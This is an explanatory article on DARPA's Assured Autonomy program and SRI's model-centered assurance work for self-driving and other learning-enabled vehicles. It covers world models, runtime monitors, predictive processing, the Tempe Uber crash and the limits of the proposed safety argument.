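# Susmit Jha, SRI and model-centered assurance in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

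## The Assured Autonomy program and Jha's project at SRI

Assured Autonomy was a research program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, on how to show that vehicles and other machines with learned parts are safe. DARPA announced it in August 2017 and planned it to run from 2018 to 2022. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, took part from 2019 through Assurance for Learning Enabled Systems (ALES), a project led by the computer scientist Susmit Jha. The project's main conceptual product is the 2020 conference paper *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, by Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar. They treat the machine's internal model of the world as the main thing to assure.

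### Why learned components resist certification

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a car or a drone. To get such a system approved, engineers usually design it to written requirements, follow a safety standard while they build it, and test the product against the requirements. In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), slides for prospective bidders, the program's manager Sandeep Neema compared two braking systems to show the limits of this approach. Engineers can assure the safety of manual brake-by-wire, in which the driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the command to the brakes. According to Neema, they cannot assure the safety of an automated version that brakes to avoid collisions, which adds a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the car's dynamics.

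The first difficulty is that nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what counts as a pedestrian, whereas an engineer can specify how much braking force should follow from a given pressure on a pedal. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, the project page of another team in the program, gives much the same reason for using machine learning. Vehicles work in such uncertain surroundings that no one can design a correct algorithm for every situation, so developers train a general-purpose system on collected data, though the data cannot cover every situation either.

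Engineers cannot safely generalize from the cases they have tested to those they have not. A reviewer can check the branches of a conventional program one by one against its requirements, but cannot do the same with a neural network's weights. On its *Assured Autonomy* program page, DARPA described widely used machine learning techniques as "inherently unpredictable" and as lacking the mathematics to guarantee correctness. It added that existing safety standards mostly assume a human in the loop, and that current assurance methods assume the system stops learning once in service.

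That leaves testing by sheer volume, which takes a great many miles. If a system fails at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−λn). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester therefore needs about 3/λ miles without a failure. For a rate of one fatal crash in 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles. Showing that a machine is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more, because the tester has to tell two very small rates apart. Neema's slides cite a 2016 RAND Corporation report for the totals of 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars. Strictly speaking, the tester also has to restart the count whenever the developer retrains the network. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA (2017), in announcing the program, said that it gives very little confidence about improbable events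 with grave consequences, which are the events a safety claim mostly concerns.

Others shared DARPA's view. At an October 2019 workshop on assured autonomy, several members of a panel on safety and certification said that current certification practice does not apply well to autonomous systems (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, *Panel Summaries and Notes*, 2020).

### Assurance cases and continual assurance

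A learning-enabled component is a system part whose behaviour comes from machine learning. *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an experience report, uses a lane follower as its example. Developers train a neural network on a stream of road images and a human driver's steering, acceleration and braking at each moment, and the network learns to produce the driver's actions from the images.

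Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system within a stated context. An assurance case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system meets such a claim. Unlike a checklist standard, it requires the developer to state the goal and explain why the evidence supports it, whatever development process they followed. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) saw a growing consensus in new standards and guidance that assurance cases are valuable for learning-enabled systems.

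Suppose engineers claim that a car with the lane follower stays in its lane on dry motorways in daylight. Their argument might rest on road tests of the network in those conditions, a proof that the brakes can stop the car within its lane if the network fails, and the premise that the camera's images are like those in the training set. The engineers can complete the tests and the proof before the car leaves the factory, but they can't confirm the premise then because it depends on where the car goes. At dusk or in rain, the premise may become false, and the claim then loses its support even though nothing in the car has broken.

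DARPA addresses this with continual assurance. Developers establish provisional assurance at design time, and then they or the system itself monitor, update and re-evaluate it during operation as the system and its surroundings change. In the example, a monitor would compare incoming images with the training data and slow the car when they no longer match.

### What DARPA set out to show

Neema's slides state the goal as design and analysis methods for continual assurance, "to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017), an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, described it more concretely as unmanned aircraft operating alongside passenger planes in controlled airspace.

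DARPA divided the work into design tools, run-time monitoring, dynamic assurance cases and test platforms. Design teams would prove properties of systems with learned components and use simulation to provoke unanticipated behaviour. Monitoring teams would write software that enforces safety limits on the moving vehicle and detects when its data drift from the training data. Assurance-case teams would combine the results into an argument that a computer can re-evaluate during operation, and industrial evaluation teams would supply the vehicles and challenge problems. The slides label much of the evidence about learned components "conditional". For example, a proof about a neural network may hold only for a certain range of inputs, so a monitor must check that the inputs stay in that range.

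The slides also give numerical targets, labeled "illustration purposes". DARPA asked bidders to propose similar metrics of their own, so these figures indicate how ambitious the program was but were not binding.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design-time methods can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 of high complexity |
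| Share of computing resources spent on monitoring | none given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | none given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

"Dimensions" are roughly the variables needed to describe the system's state, such as position and speed. The last row is the boldest, because it implies that by the end of the program a team could replace tens of thousands of physical trials with between 10 and 100, and rely on proofs, simulation and monitors for the rest of the argument.

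HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, won one of the Assured Autonomy contracts in May 2018 after the government received 34 offers, according to HigherGov's contract record *FA875018C0092*, which reproduces the Defense Department's notice.

### The first phase and what followed

In January 2020, DARPA published *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, its account of the program's first 18 months. The account highlighted one demonstration in the air, one on land and one under water.

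For the air demonstration, teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked with Boeing on taxiing, in which an aircraft had to follow the centreline of an airfield and avoid obstacles. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that uses formal models to analyse systems with machine learning components. For use during operation, the researchers built an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an anomalous input and picks a safe response. They tried the tools in simulation and on a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When noise or an obstruction degraded the camera feed, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. This is direct evidence that a monitor can detect a failing sensor and act in time, but a taxiing aircraft moves slowly and can nearly always stop safely,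 which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

HRL worked on the Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. HRL's researchers used mathematical analysis to find conditions in which a neural network would misbehave, and confirmed in simulation that those conditions led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted points from a laser scanner into ground and not-ground so the vehicle could find obstacles in its path. DARPA reported that the method satisfied mathematically verified correctness properties and performed significantly better than a baseline.

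Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a prior map. Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain supported modelling, data collection, training and verification. The vehicle needed only basic guidance about the mission and, by DARPA's account, much less time and energy than before. This is mostly evidence that the vehicle was useful, since a faster inspection does not by itself strengthen the safety case.

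DARPA's account did not include the number of runs, the rate of missed hazards or a comparison with the targets in the table for any of the three. Neema said that "important work needs to be done in subsequent phases" before the technologies could become eligible for real-world deployment. The second phase was meant to cover more hazards and make the methods more robust to changes in the environment.

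The end of the program is less well documented. By May 2022 its lead was William Martin, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Vanderbilt's project ended in April 2022, as originally scheduled, while HRL's contract ran until September 2024. DARPA's program page reports no final results against the 2017 targets. It directs readers to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which hosts Vanderbilt's design studio, VerifAI, a theorem prover for control programs, several verifiers for neural networks and an editor for assurance cases. One tool uses predictive coding to quantify the uncertainty of machine learning models, an approach similar to the perception scheme in the SRI paper. The program's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* mention a planned second release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and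 a research community that now holds competitions in neural network verification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses the program's underwater vehicle as a case study.

The program's documented output is research evidence and tools that someone could use in seeking certification, but not certification itself. Certification is a decision by an authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, that a particular system may enter service for a particular use, and an assurance case is at most an input to that decision. DARPA's program page and its account of the first phase don't mention any regulator that accepted a system based on the program's evidence. An approval would be in the regulator's own records, so this doesn't rule one out. But according to the briefing charts, challenges remain for machine learning in safety-critical systems, which makes it seem unlikely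 that a regulator had already been persuaded.

### ALES and Susmit Jha

SRI joined the program late. Caltech's share of ALES began on 1 September 2019, when the first phase had about two months left, and DARPA's account of that phase does not mention SRI. The contract number was FA8750-19-C-0089. According to a later description by SRI, Jha led the SRI team, with Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as subcontractors. Murray Wiki's *Assurance for Learning Enabled Systems*, a Caltech project page, names Chuchu Fan as the collaborator at MIT and gives 30 June 2021 as the end of Caltech's part, which paid for one postdoctoral researcher and half a graduate student. Caltech's task was planning under uncertainty, using a probabilistic notion of safety in the first year and measures of risk in the second.

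ALES was small by the program's standards. SRI puts its funding for the project at $2.02 million, while Vanderbilt received $7.4 million and HRL's contract grew to a potential $12.6 million. Duration accounts for part of the gap. Vanderbilt's money covered four years, or about $1.85 million a year. If SRI's work lasted 22 months, as Caltech's did, it had about $1.1 million a year. SRI's figure may also exclude what the subcontractors received, since it is listed as "SRI funding". ALES is the only Assured Autonomy project on that list, but the list seems to cover only Jha's research group, so another part of SRI could also have had a role in the program.

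Jha came to the problem from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. His doctoral thesis at Berkeley combined learning from examples with deductive proof for program synthesis, in which a computer constructs a program to meet a given requirement. ALES needed a similar mixture, since one part of the system learns from data and another has to come with guarantees. Jha was a technical director at SRI before he moved to DARPA as a program manager in August 2025, according to DARPA's profile, *Susmit Jha*.

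At DARPA he runs Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), a program to develop ways for large groups of AI agents to coordinate without a central controller and still stay under human control, even when some of them fail or go rogue. DARPA's program page, *DICE*, limits the work to simulation. Proposals closed on 25 August 2026, and DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 1 February 2027 in its solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026).

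## The world model as the thing to be assured

*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* divides an autonomous system's functions into perception, which turns sensor data into a world model, and action, which uses that model to plan movements toward a goal that people have set. Jha, Rushby and Shankar separate the two because they think engineers already know how to make action safe if the model is good enough.

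Finding a good plan may take machine learning, but checking whether a given plan is safe usually does not. A monitor built from conventional software can do the checking and override unsafe plans. Their example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules promoted by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, under which a car must never cause an accident, whatever other drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defined a safe following distance for this purpose. It is the gap that prevents a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car reacts late and brakes only moderately:

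d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is its moderate braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. Suppose ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 56.5 m. If the front car is travelling at only 10 m/s, the safe distance is about 75 m. Conventional code calculates both distances correctly, but if the monitor's model has the front car at 20 m/s when its actual speed is 10 m/s, the monitor will approve a 60 m gap that is about 15 m too short.

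Koopman, Osyk and Weast raised this difficulty about RSS itself in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). A car that applies the rules needs some knowledge of both vehicles, the road's geometry and the operating conditions, and uncertainty about any of these complicates the guarantee. The problem of learned perception therefore remains even with a monitor, because the monitor's assurance depends entirely on the accuracy of the model.

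### Two kinds of monitor

An independent monitor avoids some of that burden by doing its own sensing, often very crudely. Automatic emergency braking, for example, works almost directly from radar. Such a monitor can also check that the car is still in the conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight. Jha, Rushby and Shankar endorse independent monitors for both jobs, but point out that a monitor with no access to the main system's plan can make things worse. If the main system moves over to leave room for a cyclist, a lane-keeping function acting as the monitor could detect only that the car is leaving its lane, and steer back toward the cyclist.

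An integrated monitor examines the plan several time steps ahead, so it needs a model nearly as rich as the main system's. If engineers build this second model with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate and raise false alarms. If it is just as accurate, the main system could have used conventional software too. If they build it with machine learning, they again have to assure a learned model, and this one will probably have had less money and testing than the first. The SRI authors therefore prefer an integrated monitor that shares the main system's model, or builds a variant from much the same sensors and software. Their term for the model the monitor relies on, whether shared or a variant, is the "assured model". If a shared model misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the monitor will miss the pedestrian too, so the authors put all their effort into the model's accuracy.

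Rushby has since given simple guards a larger role. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend several layers of protection for the near term. In their example, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Emergency braking alone would stop the car harshly at the last moment. A middle layer with a simpler learned model could instead treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early. They still think assuring the primary model is the better solution if someone can find a way.

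### Models that err on the safe side

Jha, Rushby and Shankar require the model to be safely approximate, meaning that any plan that is safe in the model M must also be safe in the real world W. The model does not have to be exact, and it may rule out plans that would have been safe in W.

For example, a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop once it starts braking. A pedestrian stands 18 m ahead. The table compares three plans in the real world and in two inaccurate models.

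| Plan | Car stops after | Model with pedestrian at 15 m | Real world, 18 m | Model with pedestrian at 21 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 10 m | looks safe | safe | looks safe |
| Brake after 0.6 s | 16 m | looks unsafe | safe | looks safe |
| Brake after 1 s | 20 m | looks unsafe | unsafe | looks safe |

Both models are wrong by 3 m, but for these plans only the 15 m model is safely approximate. Its only drawback is that it needlessly rules out the second plan. The third plan looks safe in the 21 m model but would hit the pedestrian.

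A model that places the pedestrian too near can still be unsafe. In a fourth plan, the car swerves around her and returns to its lane 17 m ahead. This looks safe in the 15 m model, but in the world the car hits her. A model that marked the whole stretch from 15 to 21 m as occupied would be safely approximate for all four plans. A model that marked every space as occupied would also meet the definition, but the car would never move. Koopman, Osyk and Weast found that, in practice, uncertainty about operating conditions makes it difficult to keep a car safe and still leave it enough freedom to drive.

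The definition also limits what the model can be made of. Safety requirements are stated in human terms, such as "don't hit a pedestrian", so the model has to contain pedestrians. The SRI researchers call such a model naturalistic. For a car, it would include a list of detected objects with the position, size, speed, type and likely intent of each, a grid showing which patches of ground are occupied, and a record of the traffic lanes. A neural network trained without this constraint may instead encode a scene in latent variables, which are quantities learned during training that need not correspond to anything a person could name. A planner can use latent variables, but an engineer cannot write a rule about pedestrians for a monitor if no variable represents them.

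### Reasoning backwards

In an ordinary vision system for a car, a neural network detects objects in each camera image, a tracker links them to their earlier positions and predicts where they will go, and a fusion stage combines the results with the car's location. Information flows from the sensors to the world model. Jha, Rushby and Shankar call this anti-causal because objects in the world cause the images, and the network has to work back from image to object, even though many different scenes can produce the same image.

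Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, explained the difference with a blurred surveillance photograph of a face. One can try to undo the blur directly, or train a network on pairs of sharp and blurred faces to output a sharp one. Both methods work backwards from the blurred image to the face. The forward method starts with a candidate sharp face, calculates how it would look when blurred, and revises the candidate until its blurred version matches the photograph. Calculating the blur is easy because blurring a known face has only one result.

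The SRI authors' main evidence that the backward method is fragile comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still make a network misclassify them. Researchers have produced the same effect in the physical world by putting small stickers on traffic signs. The SRI authors think most work on adversarial examples misses their significance by treating them as attacks to defend against. They take the examples to show that a correctly classified image may have several misclassified ones only a few pixels away, and that those could occur naturally, without an attacker. They attribute this to the way networks learn, which they describe, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as very sophisticated curve fitting.

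That does not establish how often such failures occur on real roads, and the authors offer no rate, but it is a concrete reason not to generalize from tested images to similar untested ones. For the same reason, they reject two popular remedies as insufficient. Changing a few pixels can often fool a detector of unfamiliar inputs as well, and a group of networks voting on the same image may all fail together. They put more hope in using different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, which plausibly fail for different reasons, though a system can still combine its sensors badly.

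### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sequence of events below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
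|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, a laser scanner) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
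| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and predicted its path from the new label alone. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Under either assumption, the software could not predict a path across the road, although a few seconds of recorded positions would have shown the woman walking across it. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. It delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

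Jha, Rushby and Shankar conclude from this that the tracker's model of the world was too poor and that the software updated it without regard to what it already contained. A model built up over several seconds holds far more information than one sensor reading, so a single reading should rarely overturn it. They overstate when they write that the tracker never established a trajectory for the victim. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which they cite, records several predicted paths, all wrong until it was too late. Their diagnosis still holds, because the software kept making errors by discarding the history.

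Uber made a similar repair after the crash, changing its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes, so the replay cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

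The crash is at least as good an argument for independent monitors. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it automatically switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed, so the world model was one failure among several.

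### Predicting what the sensors will report

Predictive processing, the method that Jha, Rushby and Shankar propose, reverses the usual flow from sensors to model. The system starts with a model built in the ordinary way from a few frames of sensor data. It projects that model forward to the next instant and calculates what each sensor should report. Each sensor's software returns the prediction error, which is the difference between prediction and observation. The system uses this error to correct the model, then repeats the cycle.

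One advantage is that predictions help the software interpret sensor data. A program that searches every whole camera frame for lane markings does unnecessary work and may fail where the paint has worn away. If the model already includes the lanes, the program can search near their expected positions, and the system can extrapolate across gaps. Predictions also help identify objects. Bicycles mostly travel with the traffic and pedestrians mostly cross it, so a system can consider both hypotheses and favour the one with smaller prediction errors. In Tempe, a bicycle hypothesis would have predicted movement along the lane, and its errors would have grown as the woman kept walking across.

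The reversal is only partial. The authors expect predictions to work best at the level of detected objects, since predicting individual pixels means predicting irrelevant details such as colour. But those objects still have to be detected, normally by a network that works backwards from the image. Predictive processing continuously checks this fragile component but does not replace it.

The authors liken the scheme to a Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the quantity, takes a measurement, and settles on a value between the two that lies closer to whichever is more reliable. Their paper has no mathematics, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian is 20 m away, with a variance of 0.25 m², and the sensor has a variance of 0.75 m². The share of the prediction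 error that the filter accepts is

K = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

A reading of 20.4 m gives an error of 0.4 m, so the estimate moves by a quarter of that, to 20.1 m. Its variance falls to 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 m², because the reading has added information.

If the reading is instead 26 m, it is six standard deviations from the prediction, because the variance of the prediction error is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 m² and its standard deviation is therefore 1 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one this large happens by chance about twice in a billion readings. A basic Kalman filter would still move the estimate a quarter of the way to the reading, to 21.5 m. That distance fits neither the model nor the sensor, and it would be unsafe for a car about to brake. The SRI design treats an error this large as surprise and stops the routine update.

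Engineers have to choose how large a deviation counts as surprising. With a threshold of three standard deviations, ordinary noise would cross it about once in 370 readings, or every 37 seconds for one object measured ten times a second. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets larger real errors go undetected. The full proposal is harder than this example because its model includes types and intentions as well as distances. For that, the authors point to approximate Bayesian methods, which start from the model's probabilities and revise them after each observation.

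### Surprise and the second level

Surprise can reveal a fault that no individual detector recognises. Suppose an overturned truck blocks the road and the object detector fails to identify it because its training data included few overturned trucks. The truck still hides the cars beyond it, which the model predicted would stay visible. The prediction error is therefore large, and the system has reason to slow down before it identifies the truck. Small errors are reassuring only if perception does not consistently miss some kind of object, since the model will not predict objects that the system cannot detect.

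Jha, Rushby and Shankar hold that a system can respond to surprise in only three ways: by adjusting its sensors, its model or the world. The pattern of errors helps to show which adjustment is needed. If the laser scanner puts the pedestrian at 26 m while the radar and cameras still measure 20 m, the scanner is probably at fault, and the system can ignore it for a few frames. If all three measure 26 m, the model is probably wrong, and the system has to adjust it or, in extreme cases, rebuild it from raw sensor data. Adjusting the world usually means moving the car. For instance, when low sun dazzles the cameras, the car might change lanes into the shade of a truck.

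Recent work uses similar signals. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes a filter that rejects unreliable sensor inputs in simulated driving, which amounts to adjusting the sensors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that becomes more cautious as prediction error grows, which is closer to adding uncertainty to the model. This filter measures the error in latent variables, so the error does not identify what the model has wrong, such as a pedestrian or lane marking.

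Choosing a response can require knowledge that no sensor supplies, so the architecture has a second level. Level 1 is the fast predictive loop. Level 2 runs more slowly alongside it and reasons about the model with rules and background knowledge. The main example is a van on a freeway with a bicycle painted on its rear. The detector labels it a van from a distance, then changes the label to bicycle as the car gets close enough to make out the picture, much as the labels kept changing in Tempe. Level 1 predicted a van, so the new label is a surprise. Level 2 can apply the rule that bicycles may not use freeways, conclude that the object is still a van and keep its history. The example leaves out freeways where cycling is legal.

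Level 2 also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck hides part of the road, Level 2 can add a "ghost" to the model, a low-probability vehicle in the hidden space. The planner then avoids any action that would be dangerous if the ghost were real. Once the truck moves, the sensors either confirm the ghost or rule it out, and the car is ready for either result. Level 2 can also infer that another driver's view is blocked and increase the uncertainty about that car's movements, or treat a row of brake lights far ahead as a sign of trouble. All of these additions leave the planner with fewer permitted actions, which moves the model toward being safely approximate.

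Rushby suggested that in cars that keep a human driver as backup, surprise could trigger the handover and the driver could serve as Level 2. In the Tempe crash, however, the operator looked up about one second before impact, and a driver needs longer than that to work out what the software got wrong.

The design resembles a well-known account of the human mind, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and a slow, deliberate system steps in when fast, automatic perception has difficulty. The authors welcome the likeness, and slides for a 2020 talk on *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* list the human brain as "prior art". But they justify the architecture on engineering grounds, so their case doesn't depend on that theory of the brain being right.

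## The safety argument and its weak points

Jha, Rushby and Shankar sketch the safety argument for their architecture in less than two pages of *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*. It is an outline of an assurance case and rests on five premises:

1. If the world model is safely approximate, the monitor blocks every unsafe plan.
2. Small prediction errors mean that the model is safely approximate, provided that perception has no systemic faults.
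3. All other perception faults are local, meaning that they affect few inputs and pass within a few frames, and different kinds of sensor fail independently.
4. The system registers surprise whenever it should.
5. Level 2 reasoning only ever makes the model more cautious.

The authors also assume that a fault-tolerant computing platform takes care of hardware failures.

The first premise is the closest to conventional engineering, since engineers know how to verify a program that calculates stopping distances. But the monitor also needs a safe action to replace the plan it rejects. For a car at 30 m/s, doing nothing is not a safe default, and if an obstacle appears close ahead, every available plan may be unsafe. Rushby's slides for a July 2022 talk, also called *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, partly address this by having Level 2 try to move the car to a better position,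 for example by changing lanes, when very few safe actions remain. This should make such emergencies rarer, but it can't rule them out.

### Blind to red cars

If a system cannot detect red cars, its model contains none and predicts none, so its sensor readings match its predictions. The prediction error stays small until the system's car hits a red one, unless a red car raises the error earlier, such as by hiding something the model predicted would stay visible.

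The authors call this a systemic fault, a persistent misperception across a significant region of inputs. Their other examples are a sensor that places every object 10 feet too far to the left, one that gets the size of objects wrong by 10 percent, and one that misreads stop signs. Predictive processing may not detect any of these, because the prediction and the observation contain the same error. The authors accept this and require developers to eliminate systemic faults before the system enters service.

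They propose to look for such faults by comparing two models. Testers create a simulated world, render it as sensor data and feed the data to the perception software. They then compare the model the software builds with the one they started from. If the original contains red cars and the software's model doesn't, they have found the fault. On SRI International's website, Rushby also suggests disturbing the simulation, for example by obscuring lane markings, until the two models diverge, which would show how much disturbance the software can tolerate.

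### What a few million miles can show

The authors think that a few million simulated miles, some of them in rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance. By the rule of three (the 3/λ formula for failure-free testing), 3 million miles without a systemic fault would show with 95 percent confidence that such faults occur less than about once per million miles. According to the studies they cite, including RAND's, demonstrating acceptable safety takes hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles. Rushby suggests a target for self-driving cars of 5 fatal accidents per billion miles, about half the rate of human drivers in the United States. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take 600 million miles without a fatal accident, 200 times the 3 million simulated miles.

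The SRI researchers argue that their test needs fewer miles because it looks only for faults broad enough to appear in ordinary driving. Developers who rely on mileage must also encounter the rare cases, and there are a great many of them. Rushby heard of one collection of test scenarios in which 26 accounted for half of pedestrian accidents and another 5,287 accounted for the rest. Each mile of the SRI test also yields more information, because testers compare the models directly and don't have to wait for an error to produce a dangerous outcome.

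This reasoning works for red cars, which would appear within a few miles of simulated driving, but less well for faults that are rare and persistent. Suppose the detector never recognises overturned trucks, and a car meets one blocking its lane once in 10 million miles. The chance that 3 million representative miles include such a truck is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent. The fault affects too few inputs for the test to find it reliably, but it isn't brief, because it lasts for the car's whole approach. The authors divide perception faults into systemic and local, and do not discuss this middle group. Protection against these faults depends on surprise. Testers could add overturned trucks deliberately, but only if they thought of them, and the rule of three would then no longer give a rate per real mile.

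The paper also does not address the objection that the simulation may share faults with the system. If the designers leave out some kind of object, it will be missing from both models and the two will match. If the simulator and the car use the same wrong camera calibration, the simulator will draw everything displaced and the perception software will undo the displacement. The 10-foot error in the paper's example could then pass the test and reappear on the road. A detector might also recognise the cleanly drawn red cars of a simulation but miss real ones on a wet night. To find such faults, testers need real recordings with independent measurements of where everything was, which brings back some of the cost of road testing.

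### Sensors that fail together

Ignoring a sensor during a local fault, such as a reflection that confuses the radar, is safe only if the world changes little in the meantime. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 15 m in five frames, so the fault must be brief.

If other sensors are available, the system relies on those instead, and the safety argument then depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an object in one frame in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss it in one frame in a million. If fog blinds both at once in one frame in 10,000, they miss it together about 100 times as often, even if each sensor's failure rate remains one in 1,000.

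The 2020 paper called independence plausible, but Rushby was less confident in later work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, found no feasible way to validate the assumption. A numerical safety claim also needs an estimate of how much diverse components improve reliability. In their paper on models from the same year, they wrote that diversity generally does make a system more reliable, but that it is hard to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case or to estimate its size.

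### Surprises that never come

Jha, Rushby and Shankar say that a critical next step is to assess whether the system always registers surprise when it should. They suggest testing this by injecting faults into a simulation. The result will depend on which faults the testers choose, because a gradual fault is much harder to detect than a sudden one.

The Kalman filter from the earlier example accepts a quarter of each prediction error and expects errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. A 6 m jump in a pedestrian's measured distance registers as surprise. If the sensor instead drifts by 0.1 m with each reading, the prediction error from the drift settles at 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 m, well within ordinary noise. After 60 readings, or six seconds, the sensor is wrong by 6 m and the model by 5.7 m, but the drift alone has never brought the prediction error near the threshold for surprise. A second sensor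 without the drift would expose the error, but then the premise about surprise depends on the premise about independent sensors.

### Does Level 2 only add caution?

Jha and his coauthors argue that Level 2 cannot make the model less safe because its additions leave the planner with fewer permitted actions. This is true of ghosts. A plan that allows for a hidden car behind a truck is normally still safe if no car is there, so a mistaken ghost delays the car.

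When the detector relabels the van with a bicycle painted on its rear as a bicycle, Level 2 uses the freeway rule to exclude the bicycle, which removes a hazard from the model. If someone really were cycling on the freeway, legally or not, the rule would override a correct detection and might permit plans that endanger the cyclist. A cautious system would keep both possibilities and permit only plans that are safe for either.

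The paper seems to stretch a sound claim. It first makes the claim about additions such as ghosts, but its assurance argument extends it to settling uncertain sensor readings, with the van as the example, and states that all these activities "can only enhance" the safety of the model. Rushby's 2022 slides are a little more careful, saying that Level 2 "typically" increases uncertainty. But they add that this makes the model "more approximate, therefore safer", which does not follow. If Level 2 raises the probability that a car will pull out, it has to lower the probability of something else, and the monitor must still guard against both. The premise would be easier to defend if Level 2 could add hazards freely but needed separate evidence to remove one.

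Extra caution can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an emergency guard might itself cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 m apart at 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the cars collide, because stopping safely would require a gap of about 49 m. The driver behind would be to blame under rules such as RSS, but people could still be hurt.

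Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a needless stop is likely less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but the total harm also depends on how many there are. An overly cautious system may also lead its developers to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by a second because of false alarms.

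### From an argument to a failure rate

Even if all five premises are plausible, they do not by themselves give a failure rate. The target in the 2022 slides is a rate of one in a billion or lower. That figure comes from aviation. Rushby explains on his SRI International page that all the aircraft of one type fly about a billion hours in total, and that regulators require that none has a catastrophic failure in that time. No one can test for a billion hours in advance, so Rushby proposes using the safety argument as the starting point, or prior, for Conservative Bayesian Inference, which combines confidence in a design with a record of failure-free operation.

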